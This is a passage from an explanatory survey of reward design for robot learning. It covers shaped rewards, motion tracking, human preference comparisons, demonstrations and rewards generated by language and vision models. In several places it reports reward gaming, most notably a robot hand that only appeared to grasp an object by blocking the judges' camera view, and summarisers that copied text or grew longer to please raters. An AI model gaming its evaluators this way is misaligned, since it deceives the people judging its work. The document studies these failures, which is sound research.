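The part in square brackets is ordinary potential-based shaping. The rest is a direct reward for being in a good state, with a weight of 1 − γ. The agent's discount factor was 0.99, so this weight is 0.01. The tuned weights for direct shaping were between 1 and 5, so the reward for the designer's preferred posture was 100 to 500 times smaller in the potential-based version, and would still be 10 to 50 times smaller after a tenfold increase.

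The robots' height shows the same difference. The designers had chosen a target of 0.6 m by hand, as a rough guess. Direct shaping kept the robots close to that target, at an average of 0.596 m, while robots with potential-based shaping ran at 0.639 m.

Potentials therefore saved labour here rather than training time. But they didn't help with tuning the eight basic terms, which the designers had to do before the comparison began.

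### Training runs of fifteen minutes

Each of these runs took about thirty minutes on one computer, which simulated 4,096 robots at once. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) halved that time for two commercial humanoids, training them on rough ground with random pushes. The trained policies also worked on the real robots.

Seo and colleagues report that rewards for humanoid walking often have more than twenty terms, which makes them hard to tune. They used fewer than ten kinds of term and added one only when they found it necessary. The robot earned reward for following the commanded velocity, staying up and lifting its feet to a set height. It lost reward for extreme poses, crossed feet, a tilted torso and jerky actions. These penalties started small and grew as the robot learned to stay up for longer, so early in training it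 could try out movements without scoring worse than if it stood still.

Nearly the same reward worked for both robots and for three learning algorithms. This is some evidence against the worry, from the Hungry Thirsty study, that a reward tuned with one algorithm will fail with another. The designers still did plenty of tuning, but much of it was to the learning algorithm. For example, they found that a discount factor of 0.97 suited walking and 0.99 suited dancing.

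### Following recorded movement

Many designers no longer describe a good gait in numbers. In motion tracking, they record a person moving, adapt the recording to the robot's proportions, and reward the robot at each moment for matching it. *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives a typical reward. Five terms compare the robot with the recording, covering the height of its trunk and the position, rotation, speed and turning speed of its body parts. The position term is

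exp(−(average squared error)/0.3²)

so it pays 0.89 if every body part is 10 cm from where it should be, and 0.37 if every part is 30 cm away. The only other terms are a reward for staying up and penalties for jerky actions and for exceeding the joints' limits.

The recording replaces the designer's guesses about posture, stride and foot height, and provides feedback at every time step. The designer can train a different movement by changing the recording and keeping the same reward, whereas a reward written for running doesn't specify how to do a cartwheel. *BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025) used tracking to get real humanoids to perform cartwheels, sprints and jumping spins.

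*SONIC* (2025) describes tracking as supervision "without reward engineering" and extends it to 100 million frames of human movement, using 21,000 GPU hours. "Without reward engineering" is a slight overstatement, because tracking can still need hand-written reward terms. *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025) adds them to stop humanoids from shuffling, sliding their feet, standing too wide or tilting their soles. Choosing the recordings also takes effort. *LIMMT* (2026) reports that training on a carefully selected 3% of a collection gave better results than training on all of it, because useful recordings have to be varied, dynamic and physically possible for the robot.

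### Learning a kick and then learning to aim

A robot that exactly follows a recording of a human kick will miss if the ball is half a metre to the left of where it was in the recording. Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *RoboNaldo* that tracking a recording therefore adapts poorly to new ball positions and timings, while an agent with only task rewards struggles to discover a kick at all. Haarnoja's robots did discover one without a recording, but they weighed 3.5 kg, whereas the Unitree G1 that Zhong and colleagues used weighs 35 kg and has 29 joints.

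The researchers trained one policy in three stages. It first learned to copy a single side-foot kick from a video of a person, with no reward involving the ball. They then placed a stationary ball in varying positions and added rewards for hitting a target. Finally, they rolled the ball at up to 5 m/s, so the robot also had to approach it and time the kick.

In the final stage, the tracking reward weakens within 35 cm of the ball. The term for foot speed falls to 5% of its usual weight, so the robot can swing its foot as the shot requires. The term for body orientation falls only to 60%, because the robot still needs the recorded posture to keep its balance. *Locomotion-Grounded Humanoid Soccer* (2026) uses the tracking reward only during the kick.

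During a kick, the foot touches the ball for only three to five simulator steps. A ball travelling at 14 m/s then takes about a third of a second to cover five metres, and the robot takes about eighteen more actions in that time, none of which can change the shot. So after each kick, the simulator calculates where the ball would cross the goal line if only gravity acted on it, and the agent immediately earns the task reward for a predicted crossing point near the target.

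Another term covers the approach, the impact and the result:

(contact + aim) × (ball speed + force)/4

Each quantity is between 0 and 1. An earlier method multiplied position by force, which works for pushing a box but gives no reward once the foot leaves the ball. In the new formula, force drops to zero after the kick, but aim and ball speed still count. When Zhong and colleagues switched back to a reward like the earlier one, the share of free kicks that came within a metre of the target fell from 65.5% to 8.9%.

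The results below compare methods on simulated free kicks from five metres. PPO is a standard learning algorithm, used here without recorded movement. AMP rewards movement that looks human without requiring the robot to match a particular recording moment by moment. PAiD, from *Learning Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2026), first learns from thirteen recorded kicks, then adapts them to the ball.

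| Training method | Robots that stayed up | Shots within 1 m of the target |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0% | 0% |
| AMP | 42% | 3.3% |
| Tracking only | 99.9% | 9.2% |
| PAiD | 67% | 19.5% |
| RoboNaldo, after two stages | 100% | 65.5% |

Tracking alone kept the robot upright but rarely sent the ball to the target. When Zhong and colleagues skipped the tracking stage and trained on their task rewards from the start, only 1.2% of the robots stayed up. The comparison with PAiD is less informative because PAiD's designers wanted the ball to enter the goal area rather than hit a chosen point.

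The real robot took 136 free kicks from three metres and launched the ball 124 times. Of those shots, 80.6% came within a metre of the target, or about 74% of all attempts. With a moving ball, it launched the ball in 20 of 27 attempts, and about half of the 27 came within a metre. Its fastest shot reached 13.1 m/s, 59% to 71% of the speed professionals reach in open play.

This reward had 25 terms, compared with nine across all stages of Haarnoja's training, and Zhong and colleagues had to choose how far to relax each tracking term near the ball. They also wrote a controller for moving balls, which steers the robot towards the ball's predicted position and starts the kick when the ball will pass within 25 cm of the right spot. With the controller, 63.3% of shots at a moving ball came within a metre of the target, compared with 3.9% without it.

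### When tuning a reward takes less work

RoboNaldo uses a scripted rule to decide when to kick and a trained policy to perform the kick. The rule can be short because the right moment depends on only a few distances and speeds. The kick is harder to script because 29 joints must keep the robot balanced on one leg during a collision. Riding a bicycle also requires balance, but Cook could reduce it to heading and lean. Rewards have the advantage over scripts where contact and balance can't be reduced to a few quantities, and where a scripted robot can stay upright only by moving slowly.

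It also helps if success is easy to measure. A simulator can measure a robot's speed or a ball's distance from its target exactly. There is no such measure for walking normally, and most of the terms in the running reward are attempts to supply one. A recording of a person can largely provide it, but only for movements that a person can perform and a robot can copy.

None of these projects reports how many hours the designers spent, and Haarnoja's comparison shows that the trained robot was faster but not whether it took less work. The length of each training run affects how much tuning a designer can do. Testing small changes to the Lego reward would take 260 training runs. If each run took fifteen minutes on one graphics card, as for Seo's walking robots, the tests would take 65 hours. If each took 158 hours, as for Haarnoja's scoring policy, running them one at a time would take more than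 four and a half years.

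## Showing or judging the behaviour instead of writing a reward

People can often recognise or perform good behaviour even when they can't describe it in numbers. In one 2017 project, a person compared short videos of an agent, and a neural network learned a reward from the comparisons. In another that year, a person performed the task, and the agent learned from the recordings and a simple reward for success. Researchers have since extended both methods to much larger systems.

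### A backflip from 900 comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do a backflip without writing a reward for it. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip. The person could also call a tie or skip the pair.

Three processes ran at the same time. The agent practised, using rewards predicted by a neural network called the reward model. A program picked pairs of clips from this practice and showed them to the person. A training algorithm adjusted the reward model to fit all the person's choices so far.

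The reward model predicts a reward for every step in a clip. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals for two clips, the chance that the person prefers clip 1 is

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If R₁ is 3 and R₂ is 2, P is 73%. A lead of 2 points would make it 88%. If the person chooses clip 2, which had a predicted chance of only 27%, the training algorithm raises the predicted rewards for steps like those in clip 2 and lowers them for steps like those in clip 1. Christiano and colleagues also assume that people answer at random 10% of the time. This changes the 73% to 71% and keeps every prediction below 95%, so one careless answer can't distort the model too much.

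Ranking states misled many of the experts in the Hungry Thirsty study. Ranking clips is safer because the formula adds up the rewards within each clip, although a clip lasts only a second or two. Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips instead of scoring them because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing.

The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, so the person spent under four seconds on each. In that time the agent practised for about 70 simulated hours, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). Each comparison showed two 1.5-second clips, so the person saw about 45 minutes of video, and the reward model scored the rest of the practice.

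### Two hours for a hand-written reward

The researchers also wrote a backflip reward by hand, which took them two hours. In words, the code that OpenAI published is

reward = backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint power + 0.05 × backward speed)

The robot learned to flip, but OpenAI calls the result "a lot less elegant" than the flip learned from comparisons. One likely reason is that the formula rewards spinning, especially high in the air, but has no term for landing upright. A person comparing clips can see a bad landing and choose the other clip, even if they hadn't thought about landings beforehand.

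Few projects report the hours spent on both methods, so this example is useful, but it covers only one behaviour. The researchers made the comparisons themselves and also judged which flip was more elegant. The hour of comparisons doesn't include the time spent building the system that learned from them. Someone who spent a third hour on the formula might have added a term for landing.

Christiano and colleagues also tested tasks that already had a reward, which they hid from the agent. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. For Ant, a four-legged robot, human comparisons worked better than those from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, apparently because people had been told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

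Those instructions were a form of shaping. For an ordinary run with Hopper, the designers told people to look first at how far the robot moved to the right, and to use its height only to break near-ties. The designers still had to know what counted as progress, but they could describe it in a sentence, without choosing a coefficient for height.

The results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons per game. The agent never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, people favoured any progress towards passing another car, and the agent did better than one trained on the game's score. The experiments with human feedback took between half an hour and five hours of people's time. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36, and the computing about $25.

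### The hand that only seemed to grasp

OpenAI trained a robot to grasp an object by having human judges assess its behaviour on video. The robot learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. OpenAI solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth.

The Lego arm flipped its brick because the designers measured the height of the wrong point. With the false grasp, the judges knew what they wanted but couldn't see whether they were getting it. A hand-written reward could have used the exact distance between hand and object from the simulator, so the trick wouldn't have worked. A designer who relies on comparisons therefore has to think about what the judges might fail to see.

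Krakovna and colleagues point out that a reward model can also be wrong because it generalises poorly to behaviour that nobody has judged. Christiano and colleagues saw this when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, an agent trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played extremely long, repetitive rallies. The early clips showed only a beginner's play, and the model learned only part of the reward from them. People need to keep judging as the agent improves, which also gives them a chance to correct loopholes as they appear.

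A model trained on human judgements can also learn preferences that differ slightly from what the researchers wanted. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a language model trained to summarise text using 60,000 human labels. The researchers had only asked the judges to check for accuracy. The judges preferred sentences copied whole from the original, so the model learned to copy. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, judges tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models' summaries grew to the maximum length.

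Roboticists have begun to train reward models that can serve many tasks, which would spread the work of making comparisons across those tasks. *ARS* (2026) cites one called Robometer, which learned from comparisons of robots' attempts.

### Distance rewards that failed

Before the work on demonstrations, some of the same researchers tried shaped rewards on a simulated arm with seven joints in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). The arm had three tasks: pushing a box to a target, hitting a puck so that it slid to a target beyond the arm's reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. Some of the rewards penalised the distance between the object and its target, and others rewarded any reduction in that distance.

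The agent didn't solve any of the tasks with these rewards. Rescaling the distances didn't help, and neither did a reward for moving the gripper towards the object. In some runs, the agent learned not to touch the box. A clumsy agent is likely to knock the box the wrong way, so a penalty for doing that can teach it to leave the box alone.

Andrychowicz and colleagues concluded that designing a good shaped reward "may in some cases not be much easier than directly scripting the policy". Their evidence is limited, because they tried only simple formulas based on distance, without the stages of the Lego reward. But the same arm solved all three tasks almost perfectly with a sparse reward and hindsight experience replay. After each attempt, this method stores a second copy of the episode with the target moved to where the object ended up. A puck that stops 20 cm left of its target becomes an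 example of how to reach a target 20 cm further left.

This method can only help once the agent moves the object. An agent acting at random almost never grasps the box, so for the lifting task, the researchers started half the episodes with the box already in the gripper.

### Block towers from a hundred demonstrations

*Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (Nair, McGrew and colleagues, 2017) instead used recordings of a person steering a simulated arm in virtual reality to stack six blocks into a tower. The researchers kept 100 demonstrations and rejected more than half of the recordings because the person had knocked the tower over when letting go of a block.

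They combined the recordings with hindsight replay in three ways. First, each training update used 1,024 steps from the agent's practice and 128 from the demonstrations. Second, they penalised the policy π for differing from the demonstrator's action a:

L = Σ (π(s) − a)², counting only steps where Q(s, a) > Q(s, π(s))

Q is the agent's estimate of the return from an action. If Q is −20 for the demonstrator's action and −25 for the agent's own, the agent learns to copy the demonstrator. If Q is −15 for its own action, the agent ignores the demonstrator at that step. This lets the agent improve on a poor demonstration. Some experiments also started practice episodes from states partway through a demonstration.

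For the shorter towers, they used a sparse reward that the agent received only when every block was within 5 cm of its place. For taller ones, they used a step reward, which pays one point per step for each block in place beyond the bottom one. The table shows how often the agents built the whole tower:

| Tower and reward | Demonstrations and practice | The same, with starts from demonstrated states | Imitation alone | Practice alone |
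|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 blocks, sparse | 99% | 97% | 65% | 0% |
| 3 blocks, sparse | 99% | 89% | 1% | 0% |
| 4 blocks, sparse | 1% | 54% | not reported | not reported |
| 4 blocks, step | 91% | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 blocks, step | 49% | 50% | not reported | not reported |
| 6 blocks, step | 4% | 32% | not reported | not reported |

The figures for the tallest towers are rough because they come from only one training run per method for six blocks, and two for four and five blocks. Nair and colleagues also didn't test a more detailed shaped reward on these towers, so we can't tell from their experiments whether demonstrations work better than a reward like the one for the Lego bricks.

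Even the step reward led to hesitation like the Lego arm's hovering. The penalty for differing from the demonstrator pushed the agent to keep building. When the researchers removed it, an agent with four blocks to stack learned to add one block to the bottom one and then stopped. Suppose a failed attempt knocks down everything except the bottom block, and the agent has no time to rebuild. With two blocks in place, it gets 1 point per step, and a third would raise this to 2, so trying increases its expected reward only if it succeeds more than half the time. With five blocks, it gets 4 points per step and could get 5, so it needs a success rate above 80%.

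### Errors that compound

Imitation alone worked for 65% of two-block towers but only 1% of three-block towers. A three-block tower requires two placements, and if each had an independent 65% chance of success, both would succeed 42% of the time. The actual rate was much lower, which suggests that small errors in the first placement spoiled the second.

An imitator learns what to do only in states that its demonstrator visited. A small error takes it to a slightly different state, where it has fewer examples to copy and is likely to make a larger error. Even a policy with a 1% chance of a mistake at each step would complete all 250 steps of the six-block task without a mistake only 8% of the time. The demonstrator also made mistakes, but knew how to recover from them.

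One remedy is to have an expert supply the right action in the states the imitator reaches by itself. Nair and colleagues consider this difficult in practice, because the expert has to be available throughout training. *RePO-VLA* (2026) instead causes slips and displaces objects on purpose, and records how to recover from them.

The demonstrator's skill matters too. In the puck task, only 7 of the 100 demonstrations succeeded. The agent still learned from the rest because hindsight replay treats a miss as a hit on another target. An agent that only imitated would have copied the misses. With some robots, a person may be unable to demonstrate the task at all. Christiano and colleagues mention robots with many joints and very non-human bodies, and few people could steer a one-legged robot through a backflip.

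*Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) also notes that the quality of the demonstrations limits what imitation alone can achieve. Adding comparisons doesn't necessarily remove this limit. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes a method that starts with imitation and then trains a reward model, assuming that people's demonstrations are always better than the agent's attempts. This assumption is sensible while the agent is a beginner, but once the agent outperforms the person, the reward model learns from wrong comparisons.

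### Imitation first, then practice

Many of the robots that fold laundry or assemble boxes run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs motor commands. Developers usually train a VLA first by imitation. According to *Large Reward Models* (2026), further training helps with tasks that need precision or take many steps.

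*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, a method the robotics company Physical Intelligence uses to train robots from demonstrations and human judgements. *WCM* (2026) lists RECAP as one of two methods that have gained "significant traction" among researchers. The company first trains a vision-language-action model (VLA) on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot, then on demonstrations of one task, such as making an espresso. The robot then practises that task, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, a skilled operator takes over to correct a mistake.

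The reward in this second stage is the same for every task:

- 0 on the last step of a successful attempt
- −C on the last step of a failed attempt, where C is a large number
- −1 on every other step

Nothing in it refers to coffee or laundry. The main number to choose is C, which has to be large enough. At fifty steps a second, an espresso that takes 100 seconds has a return of about −5,000, so if C were 1,000, the robot would do better to drop the coffee at once.

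Such a reward doesn't identify which movements helped, so a second network learns to estimate the value V of each moment. For a successful attempt, V is minus the number of steps remaining. The advantage of an action is then

A = (rewards over the next N steps) + V(N steps later) − V(now)

Suppose V rises from −200 to −120 while the robot works for 50 steps. The advantage is −50 − 120 + 200 = 30, because the robot has made 80 steps' worth of progress in 50. If V rises only to −180, the advantage is −30. This calculation has the form of potential-based shaping without discounting, with V as the potential. The designers didn't have to write the potential, because the network learned it from the demonstrations and the marked attempts.

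The policy then trains on all the recorded actions, good and bad, with an extra input that labels each action's advantage as positive or negative. The label is positive if the advantage is above a threshold for the task, and always positive for the operators' corrections. When the robot works by itself, the policy receives the positive label. Amin and colleagues, who developed RECAP, describe human labels of success and keep the failed attempts. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* gives a different account of the method, in which a program judges success and the developers discard the failures.

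Practice more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failures. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without corrections increased the number folded per hour by 50%. Box assembly took more practice. Each round had 600 attempts without corrections and 360 with them. Output fell after the first round, then doubled after the second.

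Corrections alone would probably not have made the robot this much faster, since Amin and colleagues note that operators can't improve subtle qualities such as overall speed. The reward does encourage speed, by subtracting a point for every step. But their main comparisons are with earlier versions of the policy, so they show that practice improves on imitation but not that the robot became faster than its human demonstrators.

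In another of their experiments, the robot often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down. The researchers made the definition of success stricter, so that a shirt counted only if its collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. Judging the results spared them from writing a program to find a collar on crumpled cloth, which a shaped reward would have required.

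This approach replaces reward design with other labour. If every attempt ran to its time limit, a round of 300 T-shirt attempts at 200 seconds each would take about 17 robot-hours, and a round of 960 box attempts at 600 seconds each would take 160. People also have to reset the scene and mark the results, and Amin and colleagues list this dependence on people as a limitation. They add that the robot explores very little, which is reasonable only because imitation has already taught it to act sensibly. The demonstrations therefore help in much the same way as a shaping reward, by bringing the agent close enough to success for a sparse reward to be useful.

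Other developers are trying to automate the judging. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) cites many recent models that estimate a robot's progress or success from images.

The table below compares what each method requires, with human time where a project has reported it.

| Method | What the designer must know | What the sensors must provide | Human time | Typical failure |
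|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a shaped reward | What counts as progress, and how an agent could exploit each term | A measurement for every term | 2 hours for the backflip; seldom reported for other tasks | The agent collects rewards for progress without finishing |
| Write a controller | How to do the task, in terms of measurable quantities | The quantities that the rules use | Seldom reported; more work for each new kind of case | The robot meets a situation that the rules don't cover |
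| Compare clips | How to recognise good behaviour | A view in which judges can see what matters | Under 1 hour for the backflip; up to 5 hours in other experiments | The behaviour only looks right |
| Imitate demonstrations | How to do the task with the robot's controls | A record of the robot's observations and actions | Tens of thousands of hours of recordings for a large general policy | Errors compound, and the policy is no better than the demonstrator |
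| Demonstrate, then practise with a sparse reward | How to do the task, and how to tell whether it succeeded | The same record, and a way to check the result | 100 usable recordings for the block towers; 300 to 960 attempts per round for laundry and boxes, after demonstrations | The agent stops at a safe partial result or explores too little |

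## Rewards written by language and vision models

Much of the work of shaping a reward is trial and error. Researchers have begun to hand it to language models, which can write a reward as code, and to models that judge progress from images or text. These systems save people much of the tuning, but people still supply a measure of success and some knowledge of the task.

### Four hundred rewards for one task

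Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, used OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to write rewards for simulated robots. Their method works as follows:

1. GPT-4 receives a short description of the task and the simulator's code, without any existing reward. The code shows which quantities a reward can use, such as the positions of the fingertips.
2. GPT-4 writes sixteen reward functions.
3. A program trains a policy on each one and scores the policy with the task metric.
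4. The program takes the reward with the best score and lists how each of its terms, and the task metric, changed during training.
5. GPT-4 reads this list and writes sixteen revised versions of that reward.

The search writes sixteen rewards in each of five rounds and runs five times from scratch, so it can try 400 rewards for one task. Writing sixteen at a time also protects against faulty code. If each reward independently had a 50% chance of crashing, the chance that all sixteen would crash is one in 65,536.

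The list of terms helps GPT-4 find the cause of a low score, which the score alone doesn't show. If one term hardly changes during training, GPT-4 can rescale or replace it. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the task metric, the average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

One of the printed examples is a reward for turning an object in a robot hand. The first version added the distance between the fingertips and the object, so the hand earned more by keeping its fingers away. A revision replaced this with a term that is highest when a finger touches the object. GPT-4 also added a penalty for turning faster than a speed of 0.5:

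penalty = 0.2 × exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5))

The penalty falls from 0.2 just above the threshold to about 0.001 at a speed of 1.5, so the hand loses less reward the faster the object turns. This is probably a mistake, but the search can keep such a term because it selects rewards only by the score of the resulting policy.

On 29 tasks, Ma and colleagues compared the method's rewards with those written by the tasks' own designers. They report that the generated rewards did better on 83% of tasks. That figure seems to include ties, since they also say the generated rewards matched or beat the human ones on all nine tasks in one benchmark and fifteen of twenty in the other, which is 24 of 29. People had tuned the learning algorithm's settings to work with the human rewards, which gave those rewards an advantage. But the search chose its rewards by the same metric used for the comparison, while the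 human designers may have had other aims too, such as smooth movement.

The benchmarks' designers supplied that metric for every task. In the 20 two-handed tasks, it records only whether the robot succeeded. The method therefore turns a human-written measure of success into a reward an agent can learn from.

On every task tested, a search that started from a human reward did better than both that reward and a search from scratch. Ma and colleagues suggest that people know which quantities matter but are less good at building a reward from them. The simulated cyclist's designers likewise knew that distance to the goal mattered but had trouble building a reward from it.

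People also helped with the hardest task, in which a simulated hand spins a pen. The researchers first trained the hand to turn the pen to random positions, then to follow the sequence of positions that makes up a spin. A hand trained only on the full sequence never completed a spin.

### Mistakes in generated rewards

In *Game On*, Zhang and colleagues used Gemini to judge from plots of learning curves whether training had finished, but people wrote the rewards.

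In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied what goes wrong when a language model writes a reward without a large search. They mainly used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and tested its rewards on nine grid-world puzzles. In DoorKey, for example, the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. The table shows success rates for six of the puzzles, averaged over ten runs.

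| Puzzle | Sparse reward only | Reward generated once | Reward generated and revised | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| DoorKey, 5 × 5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

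Agents trained with a reward generated once performed worse than agents trained without shaping in LavaGap, FourRooms and the small DoorKey. In the other three puzzles, no method succeeded more than 8% of the time.

One of the most damaging mistakes was giving the agent a small reward at every step, which Wang and colleagues call reward flooding. One reward function for DoorKey gave 0.02 for each step forward, so the agent walked in circles collecting it and solved the puzzle only about 5% of the time. Haiku's code also mixed up the numbers that stand for actions in the program, or used information that the program didn't provide. Less often, a bonus was too small to have any effect.

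To catch these mistakes, Wang and colleagues trained an agent on each reward for 500 episodes and used a program to check the results against simple rules. The program warned of reward hacking if the average return was above 0.5 but the success rate was below 20%, and of shaping that was too weak if both were below 0.1. Haiku then revised its code using the results, any warnings and a list of common mistakes. Full training began after up to three revisions.

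In one run on the large DoorKey, the first reward gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 per step for holding the key. Holding the key for 25 steps therefore gave as much reward as opening the door, and the agent solved the puzzle in 29% of attempts. Haiku removed the reward for holding the key and added a bonus for getting further across the grid, which raised the success rate to 67%. Larger bonuses raised it to 78%. The final version dropped the bonuses for exploring and penalised the agent for staying still for more than 60 steps. In full training, the agent succeeded 99% of the time.

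Much of the improvement came from the list of common mistakes. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with different feedback:

| Feedback to Haiku | DoorKey, 8 × 8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Results, list of mistakes and warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Results and list of mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Results only | 68.6% | 11.5% |

The first two rows differ too little, given the variation between runs, to show that the warnings helped. The list advised against rewards at every step and explained the action numbers, so it gave Haiku some of what a human designer learns by trial and error.

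In a stricter test, three language models received a full description of the program and advice on avoiding these mistakes before they wrote their first reward. None of them misused the program in any reward that the researchers tested.

| Model | DoorKey, 8 × 8: first reward | After revision | KeyCorridor: first reward | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% | 94.6% | 52.1% | 46.5% |
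| Opus 5 | 91.1% | 99.9% | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% | 99.6% | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six changes was statistically reliable once the researchers corrected for making six comparisons. They also tried a small search with Haiku, which wrote two rewards and then two revisions guided only by the results. With the same number of model calls and training episodes as the diagnostic method, the search reached 98.4% on DoorKey and 61.7% on KeyCorridor. So with good instructions, diagnosis had no clear advantage over trying several rewards and keeping the best.

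The diagnostic rules did harm on tasks with no measure of success. The simulated robots HalfCheetah and Hopper earn reward for moving forward, but neither task defines success. The program therefore recorded a success rate of zero, while HalfCheetah's average return was around 2,000. It warned of reward hacking after every test, and Haiku responded by removing useful parts of the reward.

Wang and colleagues replaced these rules with a check on whether the return was rising. This stopped the false warnings but brought no reliable improvement. Hopper mostly needed more training. With its ordinary reward and 1,600 episodes, it reached an average return of 882, compared with 525 for the original diagnostic method in the same total number of episodes.

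### A potential learned from pictures

A model can also judge progress directly, without writing code. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) uses vision-language models, which take images and text as input, to build a potential function for robot arms.

While the arm practises, a program stores pictures of the scene. Every 4,000 steps, it picks twenty random pairs of pictures and asks the model which one is closer to a goal such as "Open a drawer". A neural network learns a score r for each picture from these answers, using the same formula that Christiano and colleagues used for comparing clips. The potential is

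Φ(s) = 0.9 × σ(r(s))

where σ converts any score to a number between 0 and 1. The potential is zero in a state that ends the episode. The agent receives its sparse reward plus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The factor of 0.9 keeps the potential below the reward of 1 for reaching the goal. If the episode ended there, the agent would lose at most 0.9 in shaping, so reaching the goal would still pay.

Wrong answers from the model can slow learning, but the invariance theorem guarantees that they can't change which policy is best, even though the potential changes during training. This guarantee depends on the sparse reward, which the researchers took from the simulator's exact record of whether the object was in its goal position.

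Müller and Kudenko checked the model's answers on 10,000 pairs of pictures for each of seven tasks and found that they were often wrong. The model was right 75% of the time for opening a microwave, 59% for pressing a button, and slightly less than half the time for opening a drawer or a door. Always choosing the first picture would have been right 49.5% of the time.

Even an accuracy of 59% can be useful. For the button, the model chose the second picture in 81% of pairs. Combined with the accuracy, this implies that it chose the second picture about 90% of the time when that picture was better and about 70% of the time when it was worse. The program shows the pictures in random order, so the preference for the second one mostly cancels out. Over many pairs, the network can learn from the remaining difference of 20 percentage points.

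The learned potential sped up learning on all seven tasks compared with the sparse reward alone, though only slightly for the drawer and the door. For the button, it also worked better than a hand-written shaped reward. An earlier method, RL-VLM-F, uses the network's score directly as a reward. When Müller and Kudenko added that score to the sparse reward, the agent learned worse policies for pressing the button, turning on a burner and flipping a light switch. These results come from five training runs per method.

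They also replaced the model with a program that knew the correct answers and gave wrong ones at a chosen rate. On the door task, learning clearly sped up once at least 60% of the answers were right. Agents still learned the task when every answer was wrong, although they tended to start more slowly than with the sparse reward alone.

For the three kitchen tasks, the instructions to the model included the goal and a way to compare two pictures. The model had to compare the state of the target object first. If that was the same in both pictures, it had to prefer the one with the gripper closer to the object. These instructions outline a shaped reward in words. Whoever wrote them still had to know those two steps, but not how many points to give for each centimetre of distance.

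### Milestones for agents that read and write

In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated language models' progress on tasks in simulated worlds, such as finding a cup, cleaning it and putting it away. They gave a model a description of the task and one successful solution, and the model wrote an ordered list of milestones with a value for each. In one example, seeing the cup is worth 0.10, picking it up 0.25 and carrying it to the sink 0.40.

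During training, the same model reads a record of the agent's actions and identifies which milestone the agent has reached. That milestone's value is the potential Φ. With a discount factor of 0.99, picking up the cup after seeing it earns a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.25 − 0.10, or about 0.15. At this stage the model has no access to the successful solution, and its weights stay fixed.

Zhao and colleagues deliberately gave up the invariance guarantee. They calculated each shaping reward with a discount factor of 0.99 but summed the rewards with a factor of 0.94, so the potentials no longer cancel. For example, one attempt might reach a potential of 1 and stay there, while another reaches 1, falls to 0 and returns to 1. If we ignore the ordinary discounting, the second attempt earns 0.0475 less. This gives the agent a reason not to undo its progress, even when it could still succeed afterward.

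Before training any agents, the researchers tested whether models could recognise progress. Across two benchmarks, seven models identified the more advanced of two attempts 92.5% of the time on average. They chose the right milestone 74.7% of the time, compared with 15% to 20% for guessing. In one benchmark, the researchers left out pairs with nearly equal progress, which made the comparisons easier.

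They then trained three small language models with GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question. They trained each model once with a reward only for success and once with the milestone rewards added. The milestones raised the success rate in all six combinations of model and benchmark, by 3.1 to 8.3 percentage points. The largest gain was from 66.4% to 74.7%. One likely reason is that GRPO has nothing to compare when only success is rewarded and every attempt at a task fails. With milestones, it can still separate an attempt that found the cup from one that didn't.

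The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the model's general knowledge, because the milestones also drew on a successful solution to each task. The agents rewarded only for success did not have these solutions. Training those agents to imitate the solutions first might have helped as much.

### What people still supplied

All four methods depended on a measure of success that people had written or built into the simulator. They differed more in the other knowledge they needed and in how much computation they used.

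| Method | What people supplied besides the measure of success | What the computer did |
|---|---|---|
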